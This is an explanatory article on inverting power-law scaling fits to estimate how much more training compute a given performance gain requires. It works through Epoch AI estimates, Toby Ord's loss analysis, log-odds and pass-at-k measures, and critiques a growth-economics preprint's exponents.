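# Estimating the compute needed for a performance gain by inverting a power-law scaling fit

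## Training compute, performance scores and power laws

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates an AI model's performance to the resources used to train it, in this case computation. Over wide ranges, performance often improves as a small, fixed power of the amount of computation. Researchers usually use the curve to predict performance from the size of a training run. They can also invert it to estimate how much more computation a given improvement would take. This requires a count of the computation, a measure of performance, and the exponent that relates the two.

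### Counting the operations

A language model is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the model takes in text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). The training software then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more probable. Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition.

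The training compute count covers the final training run but not the experiments before it. Leaving those out can change which of two models appears to have used more compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's development as a whole probably took more.

For most language models there is a shortcut. Running the model forwards on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many. The reason, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, is that each layer needs two separate calculations there, each about as long as the forward one. Two plus four makes six, so

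C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, counting a token again each time the training repeats it. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters. With about 15.6 trillion tokens the rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is the figure in Epoch AI's list of large models. In a mixture-of-experts model, where each token passes through only some of the parameters, N should include only the active ones.

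When a developer publishes neither N nor D, one can still estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chip's peak speed, and the share of that peak the run achieved, typically 30 to 50% for large runs. Epoch AI's *Estimation* applies this method to OpenAI's ImageGPT. OpenAI reported roughly 2,500 days of work on a V100 chip, whose peak is 125 trillion operations a second. At an assumed 30% of peak, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

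Epoch AI gives each of these estimates a 90% range, which is within a factor of 3 for the best-documented models, 10 for moderately documented ones, and 31 for those whose estimates are speculative.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run on public record, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This estimate is uncertain because it relies on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. Several other leading developers disclose too little for any direct estimate. Even so, the record has clearly risen since 2020, when the largest model, GPT-3, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The Grok 4 estimate is more than 1,600 times that. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold.

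### Scores, errors and loss

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's score on it is usually the share it gets right. The score cannot exceed 100%, and on a multiple-choice test with four options it is rarely much below 25%, the average score from random guessing. The error rate is 100% minus the score, so a score of 90% is an error rate of 10%. The error rate can keep halving without ever reaching its lower limit of zero.

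Loss is a finer measure. It is the average, over all tokens in a test text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. Loss has no upper limit, and it would reach zero only if the model gave every correct token a probability of 1. No model can predict ordinary text perfectly, so the lowest achievable loss is above zero, and many fitted curves include a floor for that reason.

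Scaling laws for language models primarily describe loss. Converting loss to a benchmark score takes another step, which changes the shape of the curve. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) examined 36 model sizes across five orders of magnitude of compute. Overall scores roughly followed an S-curve, staying nearly flat while models could hardly do the tasks, rising steeply in the middle, and flattening again near the top. A power law fitted to a percentage score can therefore describe at best part of that curve.

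### The shape of a power law

A power law has the form

P = k × C^b,

where P is performance, C is training compute, k is a constant that depends on the units, and b is the exponent. Take the logarithm of both sides and it becomes

log P = log k + b × log C,

which is the equation of a straight line with slope b. That is why researchers plot scaling data on log-log axes, where each step along either axis stands for a multiplication. If the points lie on a line, a power law fits them, and the slope is the exponent. For quantities that should fall, such as loss or error, the line runs downhill and the formula has C^(−b). The exponent b is here always the positive number, the slope without its sign.

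The slope of a log-log line is also what economists call an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity for each one percent change in another. This is because a small step along a logarithmic axis corresponds to a small percentage change. With b = 0.1, one percent more compute raises performance by 0.1 percent. In a power law this ratio is the same everywhere along the curve, which is a strong assumption but makes the law convenient to use.

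Large changes in compute require calculating the power itself. With b = 0.1, ten times the compute multiplies performance by 10^0.1 = 1.26, a hundred times by 1.58, and a thousand times by 2.00. If the quantity is a loss, the exponent is negative, so ten times the compute multiplies it by 10^-0.1 = 0.79.

People often confuse two other curves with a power law. In a logarithmic law, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. In an exponential law, each fixed addition of compute, say nine more units, multiplies performance by the same factor. In the table, all three curves start at a score of 40 on an imaginary scale with no upper limit, and are set to agree after the first tenfold increase.

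| Compute | Power law, b = 0.1 | Logarithmic law | Exponential law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 50.4 | 50.4 | 50.4 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 60.7 | 504 |
| 1,000 | 79.8 | 71.1 | 5 trillion |

The last column clearly doesn't resemble AI progress per unit of compute, but the middle two are harder to tell apart. After a hundredfold increase in compute, they differ by less than three points, which the scatter in real benchmark data can easily hide. The gap then widens in the range that projections depend on. The vertical axis of a published chart offers a quick check. If the scores fall on a straight line when only the compute axis is logarithmic, the chart shows a logarithmic law, and its slope is in points per tenfold increase in compute, not an elasticity.

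For quantities that fall, an exponential curve is a more serious alternative to a power law, because it could describe a loss that drops by the same fraction with each equal increase in resources. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) tested this on very small models trained to predict random walks on a random network. Power laws fitted better. The best exponential's mean squared error was about 24 times the power law's when the amount of data varied, and about 7 times when model size varied. These are toy systems, and compute was not the variable, but the result is evidence against the idea that the power-law shape is just a product of plotting conventions.

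*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, advises treating the power law as a local empirical model, because its slope can differ between experimental regimes.

### Diminishing returns, in one sense only

People often sum up a small exponent as "diminishing returns", a phrase that combines two claims, only one of which is true of a power law.

Each extra FLOP improves performance less than the one before. The gain from one more unit of compute is b × P/C, and when b is small, C grows much faster than P. With b = 0.1, a developer who has already scaled up compute tenfold gains about an eighth as much from the next FLOP as before. Each tenfold increase still raises performance by the same 26% for as long as the power law holds, but it takes ten times as much compute as the previous one.

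An empirical appendix to *Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth*, a growth-economics paper, estimates b = 0.064 for benchmark scores. It calculates that tenfold compute raises performance by 15.9% and hundredfold compute by 34.3%, but wrongly concludes that "each additional order of magnitude delivers progressively smaller improvements". By its own figures, the second tenfold increase takes performance from 1.159 to 1.343 times the original, which is another 15.9% gain and a larger absolute gain than the first.

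Loss behaves differently in absolute terms, which may explain some of the confusion. With b = 0.1, successive tenfold increases in compute reduce a loss of 4.00 to 3.18, 2.52 and then 2.00. The drops shrink (0.82, 0.65, 0.52), but each loss is about 0.79 times the previous one. Whether a tenfold increase has less effect each time therefore depends on whether one subtracts or divides, and on whether the quantity goes up or down. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, recommends reading the scaling law as a ratio law, which specifies how loss changes relative to a change in compute but not which capabilities a given budget will produce. The backward calculation relies on this relationship between ratios.

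### Who asks the question, and where the exponents come from

Laboratories estimate the compute needed for a performance gain because they must choose the size of a training run before they know the result, and a wrong guess is expensive. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that many people saw GPT-4.5 as a disappointment, after reports that companies no longer got enough from scaling up to justify continuing as before. The article itself argues that the race isn't over.

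Forecasters invert the fit to estimate how much compute a milestone will require. In its 2023 study, Epoch AI extrapolated its curves to the point where models would pass human-level performance, 80%, on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, and arrived at about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Economists who model growth need the exponent because, if AI systems do part of the research, the pace of growth depends on how much those systems improve as investment in compute rises. *Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth* therefore puts its estimate of the exponent, b, into a growth model.

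The exponents these people use come from two quite different kinds of evidence.

One way to estimate a power-law exponent is to use a controlled family of models, which a single team trains by the same recipe, changing only the scale. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did this for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and found that test loss follows a power law in model size, in data, and in compute. The power law in compute assumes enough data, a model of the best size for the compute budget, and a sufficiently small batch size (the batch is the set of examples used for each adjustment of the parameters). An exponent from such a family describes how loss changes with compute if a developer keeps the recipe and uses the compute well. Exponents from different papers may not be comparable, because teams do not all fit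 the same formula. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) notes that Kaplan and colleagues used a pure power law, while several later groups added a constant.

The other kind is a regression across published models. The analyst collects benchmark scores and compute estimates for models from many developers and fits one line through them all. Mertens and colleagues (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, start with the logarithm of the error rate as a linear function of the logarithm of compute. They then estimate a version that replaces the log error rate with log-odds, the logarithm of right answers divided by wrong ones. They had to gather the token counts by hand from developers' pages and papers. They left out reasoning models because the data don't include the substantial extra computation these models do while answering.

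Regressions use benchmark scores from real products and reach larger scales than most controlled experiments, but they don't hold other factors fixed. A model from 2025 differs from one from 2020 in its data, design and training methods as well as its compute, and a simple line fit attributes some of the effect of those other changes to compute. Mertens and colleagues add a term for time to distinguish these effects from that of compute.

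The compute figures also have problems. *Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth*, whose larger sample has 131 models, puts GPT-4 at around 10^24 FLOP, roughly ten times GPT-3. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which makes the increase about seventyfold. Some of the compute figures in Epoch AI's database are themselves guesses based on benchmark scores. Epoch AI advises leaving those models out of any study of how scores depend on compute, because the fit would partly recover the curve used to make the guesses.

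## Turning a fitted exponent into a compute multiplier

The power law P = k × C^b predicts performance from compute. Running it backwards takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose a developer trains two models by the same method, an old one with compute C₁ and a new one with compute C₂. Their performance is

P₁ = k × C₁^b

P₂ = k × C₂^b.

Dividing the second line by the first removes k, which appears in both:

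P₂/P₁ = (C₂/C₁)^b.

The left-hand side is the gain factor, g, which is the improvement wanted, written as a ratio. It is 2 for a doubling and 1.1 for a 10% gain. The ratio C₂/C₁ is the compute multiplier, M, or how many times more training compute the new model needs. So g = M^b, and raising both sides to the power 1/b leaves M on its own:

M = g^(1/b).

The logarithmic form is easier to use with a calculator:

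log M = (log g) / b.

The logarithms can use any base, as long as it is the same on both sides. In base 10, the result is the number of tenfold increases in compute. With b = 0.1, doubling performance takes 0.301/0.1 = 3.01 tenfold increases, so M = 10^3.01 ≈ 1,024.

The formula also works for loss and error rates, where lower is better. For these, the power law uses C^(−b), and g is the old value divided by the new one, so g = 2 means a halving. Inverting the ratio in this way cancels the minus sign in the exponent.

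The constant k sets the height of the fitted line, and its logarithm is the intercept in a regression. Because k cancels, M does not depend on the units of compute or on whether scores run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. M also does not depend on the starting point, so under a power law, doubling performance requires the same multiple of compute for a small model as for a large one.

But k cancels only if it is the same for both models. A better training method or cleaner data can raise k, and then the new model reaches the target with less than M times the original compute. The multiplier estimates only how much more compute the gain would take if nothing else changed.

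### Why small exponents cost so much

The table gives M for three gains at six exponents.

| Exponent b | 1/b | 10% gain | 50% gain | 100% gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 6.7 | 3,325 | 1,048,576 |
| 0.064 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 564 | 50,535 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.6 | 57.7 | 1,024 |
| 0.159 | 6.3 | 1.8 | 12.8 | 78.2 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 1.37 | 3.86 | 10.1 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.15 | 1.78 | 2.69 |

The exponent matters less for a small gain than for a large one. Lowering b from 0.7 to 0.05 raises the compute multiplier for a 10% gain about sixfold, from 1.15 to 6.7, but raises the multiplier for a doubling of performance from 2.69 to over a million.

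The required compute grows as performance to the power 1/b. If b were 0.5, compute would grow as the square of performance, so doubling performance would take four times as much compute. At b = 0.1, compute grows as the tenth power, and at b = 0.05, as the twentieth.

A doubling of performance can be treated as a series of smaller gains. With b = 0.064, a 10% gain takes 4.4 times the compute. A doubling is a little more than seven 10% gains in a row (1.1^7.27 = 2), and each gain multiplies the compute required for the earlier ones, so the doubling takes more than 50,000 times the original compute.

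Successive doublings of performance compound in the same way. With b = 0.1, each doubling takes 1,024 times the compute, so two doublings take about a million times and three take about a billion. The compute multiplier for quadrupling performance is therefore the square of the multiplier for doubling it, not twice that multiplier.

Halving the exponent squares the multiplier. Going from b = 0.1 to b = 0.05 turns 1,024 into 1,024², the million in the top row. Inverted fits are so sensitive because a small percentage error in b changes log M by about the same percentage, and M by much more. If the true exponent is 0.05 and the analyst uses 0.045, 10% too low, the multiplier for a doubling comes out at 4.9 million instead of 1.05 million.

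### A worked example from growth economics

The calibration appendix of *Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth* runs the whole calculation, from a regression to a set of multipliers. That makes it a useful specimen, though not an authority on the exponent. In the notation used here, its regression is

ln P = a + b × ln C + controls + error.

P is a model's average score, between 0 and 1, across the benchmarks it was tested on. Epoch AI runs these benchmarks, which are difficult tests in areas such as graduate-level science, competition mathematics and software repair. The intercept a is the logarithm of k, so it drops out of the inversion. Controls such as architecture also drop out if the old and new models share them.

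The regression gives an exponent b of 0.064 for the full sample of 131 models from 2020 to 2025. For 56 "frontier" models from 2024 and 2025, b is 0.159. Each of these has at least two benchmark results and at least 10^23 FLOP of training compute. The working below reproduces all six multipliers that the appendix derives from these two exponents.

| Gain | log g | log g / 0.064 | M, full sample | log g / 0.159 | M, frontier |
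|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0414 | 0.647 | 4.4 | 0.260 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 0.1761 | 2.751 | 564 | 1.107 | 12.8 |
| 100% | 0.3010 | 4.704 | 50,535 | 1.893 | 78 |

The appendix's forward calculations are also correct. Doubling compute raises performance by 4.5% with the smaller exponent and by 11.7% with the larger one. With the larger exponent, a tenfold increase in compute raises performance by 44.2% and a hundredfold increase raises it by 108%. But the appendix's interpretation of these results is flawed, including its mistaken claim that each further tenfold increase adds less performance.

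The figure 50,535 is far too precise. An exponent published as 0.064 could be anything from 0.0635 to 0.0645 before rounding, and over that range the multiplier for a doubling falls from about 55,000 to about 46,000. Doubling the score also requires a long extrapolation, because training compute in the full sample runs from roughly 10^22 to 2.85 × 10^26 FLOP, a range of only about 28,500-fold. The average score in that sample is 0.519, so doubling it would take the typical model past 100%.

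The preprint doesn't use one exponent consistently either. The calibration appendix uses 0.064 for the baseline of its growth model and describes this as conservative, but its scenario analysis has a baseline of 0.08. The proofs appendix also uses 0.08. With an exponent of 0.08, doubling performance takes about 5,800 times the compute, roughly a ninth of the headline figure.

The larger disagreement is between compute multipliers of 50,535 and 78. The calibration appendix concludes that doubling performance is "effectively impossible" at the first and merely very expensive at the second. It takes the gap as a sign that scaling has become more efficient, perhaps because of better architectures, training methods and data. It also mentions a selection effect, since only successful frontier models get tested extensively.

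The regression attributes some of the benefit of better data and training methods to compute. The inversion then uses that exponent to estimate how much compute would be needed if nothing else changed, so the multiplier of 78 may be too low for a developer who only scales up an existing recipe.

The appendix cites the high t-statistics of its regressions as strong evidence that training compute "causally affects model performance". A t-statistic compares the estimated slope with its standard error, so it helps to rule out a slope of zero, but it doesn't show whether compute or something that grew along with it produced the gain. Controlled experiments leave little doubt that compute improves models, but how much of this particular slope is due to compute is uncertain. The regression accounts for less than 5% of the variation in log scores in the full sample and about 14% in the frontier sample.

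The appendix illustrates a tenfold increase in compute with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but Epoch AI estimates that step was about seventyfold. For a seventyfold increase, the appendix's exponents predict a gain of about 31% or a near doubling, rather than the 15.9% or 44.2% it gives for a tenfold increase.

It also describes a 50% gain as roughly the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on many benchmarks. With the full-sample exponent, b = 0.064, this gain should have taken 564 times the compute. GPT-4 used only about seventy times as much as GPT-3, and GPT-3.5 presumably used no less than GPT-3. So either this exponent is too low for these models, or better methods produced much of the gain. With the frontier exponent, the gain requires only 12.8 times the compute, which is at least possible.

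There are other reasons for caution. Neither appendix names an author, and Research Square, which hosts the preprint, does not peer-review manuscripts before posting them. The calibration appendix calls GPT-4.5 a "hypothetical future model", although its own data include a score of 0.737 for that model. The proofs appendix has the sentence "Wait, this suggests the premium falls, which contradicts Part 3!" in the middle of a derivation. The inverse formula is correct regardless, but the exponent of 0.064 needs better support than these appendices provide.

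Oddly, the growth model that the exponent was meant for barely responds to it. The proofs appendix derives the share of research effort that AI must supply before economic growth accelerates without limit:

(1 − φ) / (λ × (1 + b)).

Here λ measures the returns to research effort and φ measures how far existing ideas help people find new ones. With both at the baseline of 0.5, the formula reduces to 1/(1 + b). The threshold is then 94% of research effort for an exponent of 0.064 and 86% for 0.159. Between the same two exponents, the compute needed to double performance differs by a factor of about 650. The threshold varies much less because its formula divides by 1 + b, whereas the inversion divides by b alone.

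The simulated date of the transition is similarly stable. In the calibration appendix, it moves by only 1.5 years as b rises from 0.01 to 0.15, even though the multiplier for a doubling falls from about 10^30 to about 100.

Part of this stability comes from the choice of units. The model starts with a compute stock of 0.1 on an arbitrary scale, and a number below 1 gets smaller when raised to a higher power. A larger exponent therefore makes the simulated AI slightly less efficient until the stock passes 1, around year 30. The inversion avoids this artefact because it uses a ratio of compute, in which the units cancel.

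### A million times the compute to halve the loss

Toby Ord's essay *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) applies the same inversion to loss. Ord starts from Kaplan and colleagues' chart of test loss against training compute. The formula on the chart has an exponent of 0.050, so halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

This jump lies within the plotted range, so it needs no extrapolation, unlike the 50,535-fold figure. The axis labels show the loss falling from 6 to 3 as compute rises from 10^-7 to 10^-1 in the chart's units. Dividing the drop in log10 loss (0.301) by the rise in log10 compute (6) gives an exponent of about 0.05.

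Ord recommends reading the axis labels because the line's apparent steepness is no guide to the exponent. Both axes are logarithmic, and the plotting software has stretched them so that the line runs from corner to corner. Any power law plotted this way would look equally steep. On this chart, the horizontal axis covers many orders of magnitude and the vertical axis only about half of one.

To make the relation easier to grasp, Ord defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss. Halving the loss then doubles the accuracy, and the required compute grows as the 20th power of accuracy. In the same paper, the required data grows as the 11th power and the number of parameters as the 13th. Halving the loss therefore takes about 2,000 times the data, or about 8,000 times the parameters, when the other resources do not limit performance.

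Ord compares these powers with those in computer science, where people often call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as a fixed power of its size, and intractable if they grow exponentially. But the powers that come up in practice are rarely above 3. A problem with a power of 20 would seldom count as tractable, even though it meets the formal definition. In the interview *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, he stresses that the million-fold increase in compute is needed "every time" one wants to halve the error. Two halvings would take about a trillion times the compute.

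Some of the charts that Ord criticises are worse than a power law. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, it plotted accuracy on a mathematics contest against compute, with only the compute axis logarithmic. A straight line on such a chart is a logarithmic law, and its inverse is different. If each tenfold increase adds s points, then gaining d points requires

M = 10^(d/s).

When a score rises by a fixed number of points with each tenfold increase in compute, the compute multiplier needed to double it depends on the starting score. The earlier hypothetical score of 40 rises by 10.36 points per tenfold increase. Doubling it to 80 takes about 7,300 times the compute, and doubling it again to 160 takes about 53 million times the compute used to reach 80. The matching power law, with b = 0.1, would need 1,024 times the compute for each doubling. The phrase "exponential cost scaling" in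 the calibration appendix blurs the two cases, since the appendix's own formula is a power law.

Ord and the preprint also differ on how algorithmic progress changes the curve. Forethought estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year. Ord thinks this lowers the constant in front of the power law without changing the exponent. A developer would then need less compute to reach any given loss, but halving its current loss would still take a million times more compute. The preprint interprets the steeper slope among recent models as an improvement in the exponent.

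If the preprint were right, each year of progress would reduce the compute multiplier needed for the next doubling, which would matter far more than a better constant. But its evidence is weak, because when newer models are both larger and better designed, a constant that improves over time can look like a steeper slope.

### From loss to practical value

Halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute, but it is a very large improvement. A loss of 6 means the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 0.25% (as a geometric average), and a loss of 3 means about 5%. Developers have never needed so large a reduction to make a noticeably better product. By Forethought's figures, training compute rose about seventyfold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If the exponent of 0.050 held throughout, each step cut the loss by only about 19%, yet Ord himself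 describes each as a very perceptible leap.

He accepts the point. He argues in his essay that AI progress is both poor per unit of resources and impressive per year. The scaling laws show "poor but predictable scaling", but the practical effects of a lower loss may grow much faster than the loss falls. When AI companies discovered these laws, they could still spend much more. A big company could afford even a run thousands of times larger than any before, and it could be worth the price if the resulting system replaced a large share of human labour.

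The poor scaling in loss would not matter if a model's value rose fast enough with accuracy, which Ord defines as 1 divided by loss. Suppose value rises as accuracy to the power v. Accuracy rises as compute to the power 0.05, so value rises as compute to the power 0.05 × v, and v has to be 20 for value to keep pace with compute. One percent more accuracy would then have to make the model about 22% more valuable, and the 19% fall in loss from a seventyfold increase in compute would have to make it seventy times more valuable.

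If v is above 20, larger training runs give more value per FLOP. Ord notes that such increasing returns would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. If v is below 20, value per FLOP falls as runs grow. A larger run can still be profitable, but only while the value it adds exceeds its extra cost.

The essay does not estimate how value depends on loss. A reader pressed Ord on this point in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, a 2026 discussion of his essays on the Effective Altruism Forum. The commenter cited an OpenAI blog post, which they read as arguing that the value of AI systems grows exponentially along with their costs, "so the economics check out". The commenter then tried a simple model of value based on the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by how long a skilled human would need to do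 them.

If a human worker earns a constant hourly wage, a task that takes twice as long is worth twice as much. Value is then proportional to time horizon, and it grows at least as fast as compute only if the exponent relating time horizon to compute is at least 1. With an exponent of 0.7, the highest in the table of multipliers, doubling the time horizon would double the value but take 2.69 times the compute.

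The commenter found the constant-wage assumption implausible, with good reason. A system that can finish a month-long project may be worth far more than one that can finish thirty day-long tasks, if someone would otherwise have to plan the project and combine the pieces. But the value of a completed task may fall when every competitor can buy the same system. The commenter asked whether there was any evidence on how the value of models changes with their capabilities. Without it, there is little support for claiming either that the value makes up for the cost or that it doesn't.

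In the same thread, Ord said that developers switch to another kind of scaling when one requires too much compute. With reasoning models, they moved to reinforcement learning (training on tasks with a checkable result) and extra computation while the model answers, where scaling still took comparatively little compute. He doubts that the gains from reinforcement learning can continue at the recent rate, and expects developers to end up combining these methods with more of the original kind of training. If improving along one scaling curve requires a million times more compute, a developer will usually look for another curve first.

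## Choosing what "twice as good" means

The average model in either sample of *Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth* cannot double its benchmark score, because the maximum is 1 and the mean is 0.519 in the full sample and 0.667 in the frontier sample. Even the 50% gain, which supposedly takes 12.8 times the compute at the frontier exponent, would raise the average frontier model's score to 1.0005, just above the maximum.

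A test score above 50% can't double, so for a model that scores this high, "twice as good" needs another definition, such as half the error rate. A power law fitted to test scores has no upper limit, so inverting it gives a compute estimate even for a score above 100%.

A score below 50% can double, but the amount of progress this represents depends on the starting score. A model that goes from 25% to 50% and one that goes from 45% to 90% both double their scores, so a power law in the score assigns them the same multiplier. But the first model's error rate falls from 75% to 50%, while the second's falls from 55% to 10%. Other measures give these two doublings very different multipliers.

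### Percentage points

The simplest alternative is to count the points gained. At Epoch AI, Denain, in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, compared training compute with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Above 10^24 FLOP, scores rose by around 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. This is a logarithmic law, so gaining d points takes

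M = 10^(d/12).

Going from 25% to 50% then takes about 120 times the compute (10^(25/12)). Going from 45% to 90% takes about 5,600 times (10^(45/12)).

The formula fails at both ends of the scale. At the upper end, it gives a multiplier even for an impossible score of 110%. At the lower end, most models below 10^24 FLOP hardly beat the 25% expected from random guessing on GPQA Diamond's four-option questions, and some do worse because they handle the question format incorrectly. Doubling the raw score from 25% to 50% raises the score corrected for lucky guesses from zero to one third, which is not a doubling.

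The slope also describes models from 2023 to early 2025, and Denain notes that the more recent ones outperform older ones. A single pair of models can be far from the fitted line. In Epoch AI's data, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33%, and Llama 3.1-405B, from July 2024, scored 51%. By the formula, that 18-point gain should have taken 32 times the compute, but Llama had only 1.8 times as much. Better methods probably account for much of the difference.

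The slope depends on the benchmark. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, scores rose by around 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, with more scatter. At that rate, a gain of 45 points takes about 440 times the compute instead of 5,600 times.

A model can also gain points without any extra training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* describes a model that matched the GPQA Diamond score of another trained with ten times as much compute. The model with less training compute used 1.6 million tokens to work out its answers instead of 111,300, about 14 times as many. According to the paper, extra tokens stop helping beyond some point. A training-compute multiplier for a score therefore assumes a fixed amount of compute at answering time, and anyone making a projection should state that amount.

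### Log-odds

A score of 25% corresponds to odds of 1/3, 50% to odds of 1, and 90% to odds of 9. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, rises without limit as the score approaches 100%, so a gain of a few points just below 100% raises the log-odds far more than the same gain near 50%.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* uses this measure for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The benchmark is MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning with up to ten options per question. The regression controls for release period and developer to account for shared improvements in method and each company's typical efficiency, so its slope is closer than Denain's to the effect of compute alone. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, with a standard error of 0.19.

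To invert this, divide the rise in log-odds by 0.79, which gives the number of tenfold increases in compute. From 25% to 50%:

ln(1) − ln(1/3) = 1.10

1.10 / 0.79 = 1.39

M = 10^1.39 ≈ 25.

From 45% to 90%, the odds go from 0.818 to 9:

ln(9) − ln(0.818) = 2.398

2.398 / 0.79 = 3.035

M = 10^3.035 ≈ 1,080.

The second doubling takes about 44 times as much extra compute as the first, as a ratio.

The same result can be written as a power law in which the odds rise as compute to the power 0.343. This exponent is 0.79 divided by 2.303, the natural logarithm of 10. The compute multiplier is the ratio of new odds to old odds, raised to the power of about 2.91 (1/0.343). Doubling a score from 25% to 50% triples the odds, while doubling it from 45% to 90% raises them elevenfold. If "twice as good" means doubling the odds, it takes 7.5 times the compute from any starting score.

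The table shows the points and log-odds formulas beside the power law with the preprint's frontier exponent. The columns come from different benchmarks, so the important comparison is how the multiplier changes down each column, not how the columns differ as forecasts for one test.

| Doubling of the score | Power law, b = 0.159 | 12 points per tenfold compute | 0.79 log-odds per tenfold compute |
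|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 78 | 121 | 25 |
| 30% to 60% | 78 | 316 | 39 |
| 40% to 80% | 78 | 2,150 | 185 |
| 45% to 90% | 78 | 5,600 | 1,080 |
| 49% to 98% | 78 | 12,100 | 95,000 |

In the last row, the log-odds multiplier overtakes the percentage-point multiplier. A rise from 90% to 98% is only eight points, but it removes four fifths of the remaining errors. When scores are near the maximum, log-odds match how people usually think about reliability.

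It is easy to use the wrong logarithm base in this inversion. Mertens and colleagues label the variable "Log(FLOPs)" in their regression table without giving the base, but their formula for converting effects into compute shows that it is 10. Treating the coefficient of 0.79 as an ordinary elasticity of the odds would give compute multipliers of 4 and 21 for the two doublings instead of 25 and 1,080.

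The compute estimate also depends on whether scores are corrected for guessing. Mertens and colleagues rescaled the scores so that random guessing counts as zero. With ten options, a raw score of 25% becomes about 17%, and a raw score of 50% becomes 44%. Going from 25% to 50% in raw scores therefore takes about 57 times the compute, more than twice the multiple needed to go from 25% to 50% in corrected scores.

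A bigger worry is that the slope depends on the size of the models. Among major developers, the regression gives 1.10 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute for the smaller half of the models and 0.47 for the larger half. Going from 45% to 90% takes about 150 times the compute with the steeper slope and about 136,000 times with the flatter one. High scores mostly belong to large models, so the larger figure seems more relevant, but each half contains only 61 models and the compute of the largest is partly guesswork. Mertens and colleagues relied on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.AI for big proprietary models. Their data put GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6 FLOP, about eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest run on public record. If the data overstate compute at the top, the slope for large models is too flat. Mertens and colleagues found the same broad patterns when they repeated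 the analysis without the LifeArchitect.AI figures, though this also removed many of the big proprietary models.

### Several attempts at each problem

In programming and mathematics, a user may let a model try a problem many times and keep an answer that works. The usual measure for this is pass-at-k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, examined how it depends on training compute. They used Pythia, a family of eight small open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and saved copies from different points in training. On 128 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, they fitted the curve

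−ln(pass rate) = E + A × C^(−b).

E is a floor, and A and b are the constant and exponent of the part that compute can reduce. The left-hand side is zero for a perfect pass rate and grows as the pass rate falls, so it behaves like a loss.

The exponent b was 0.121 with one attempt per problem and 0.375 with 10,000 attempts. Halving the reducible part therefore takes 2^(1/0.121), or about 310 times the compute, with one attempt and about 6 times with 10,000. Both results come from the same models, and only the rule for counting a problem as solved changed.

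Neither exponent applies to the pass rate itself, so using one that way would give the wrong multiplier. At 10,000 attempts the floor is practically zero, and going from 25% to 50% halves the left-hand side, because 0.25 is 0.5 squared. This takes about 6 times the compute. Going from 45% to 90% reduces the left-hand side 7.6-fold and takes about 220 times the compute. With a single attempt the floor is about 2, so the fitted pass rate cannot exceed about e^(−2), or 14%, and no amount of compute would achieve either doubling.

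That limit comes from Pythia and its training recipe rather than from the problems, since many later models get over 90% of GSM8K right. The steepening with more attempts may be more general. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, Schaeffer and colleagues found an even higher exponent of about 0.58 at 10,000 attempts. They suggest that compute can help more on benchmarks where models are still far from perfect. But they tested only the Pythia family, the only public one that met their requirements.

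The number of attempts should match how people will use the model. Ten thousand attempts are useful to a mathematician whose software can check every proof, but not to someone who asks a medical question and acts on the first answer.

### Length of task

The time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, avoids the ceiling of a percentage score. It also has a real zero, so twice the horizon has a plain meaning. The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* combined METR's measurements of time horizons with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The fitted exponent was 0.694. A tenfold increase in compute therefore went with a fivefold longer horizon, and doubling the horizon takes

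M = 2^(1/0.694) ≈ 2.7.

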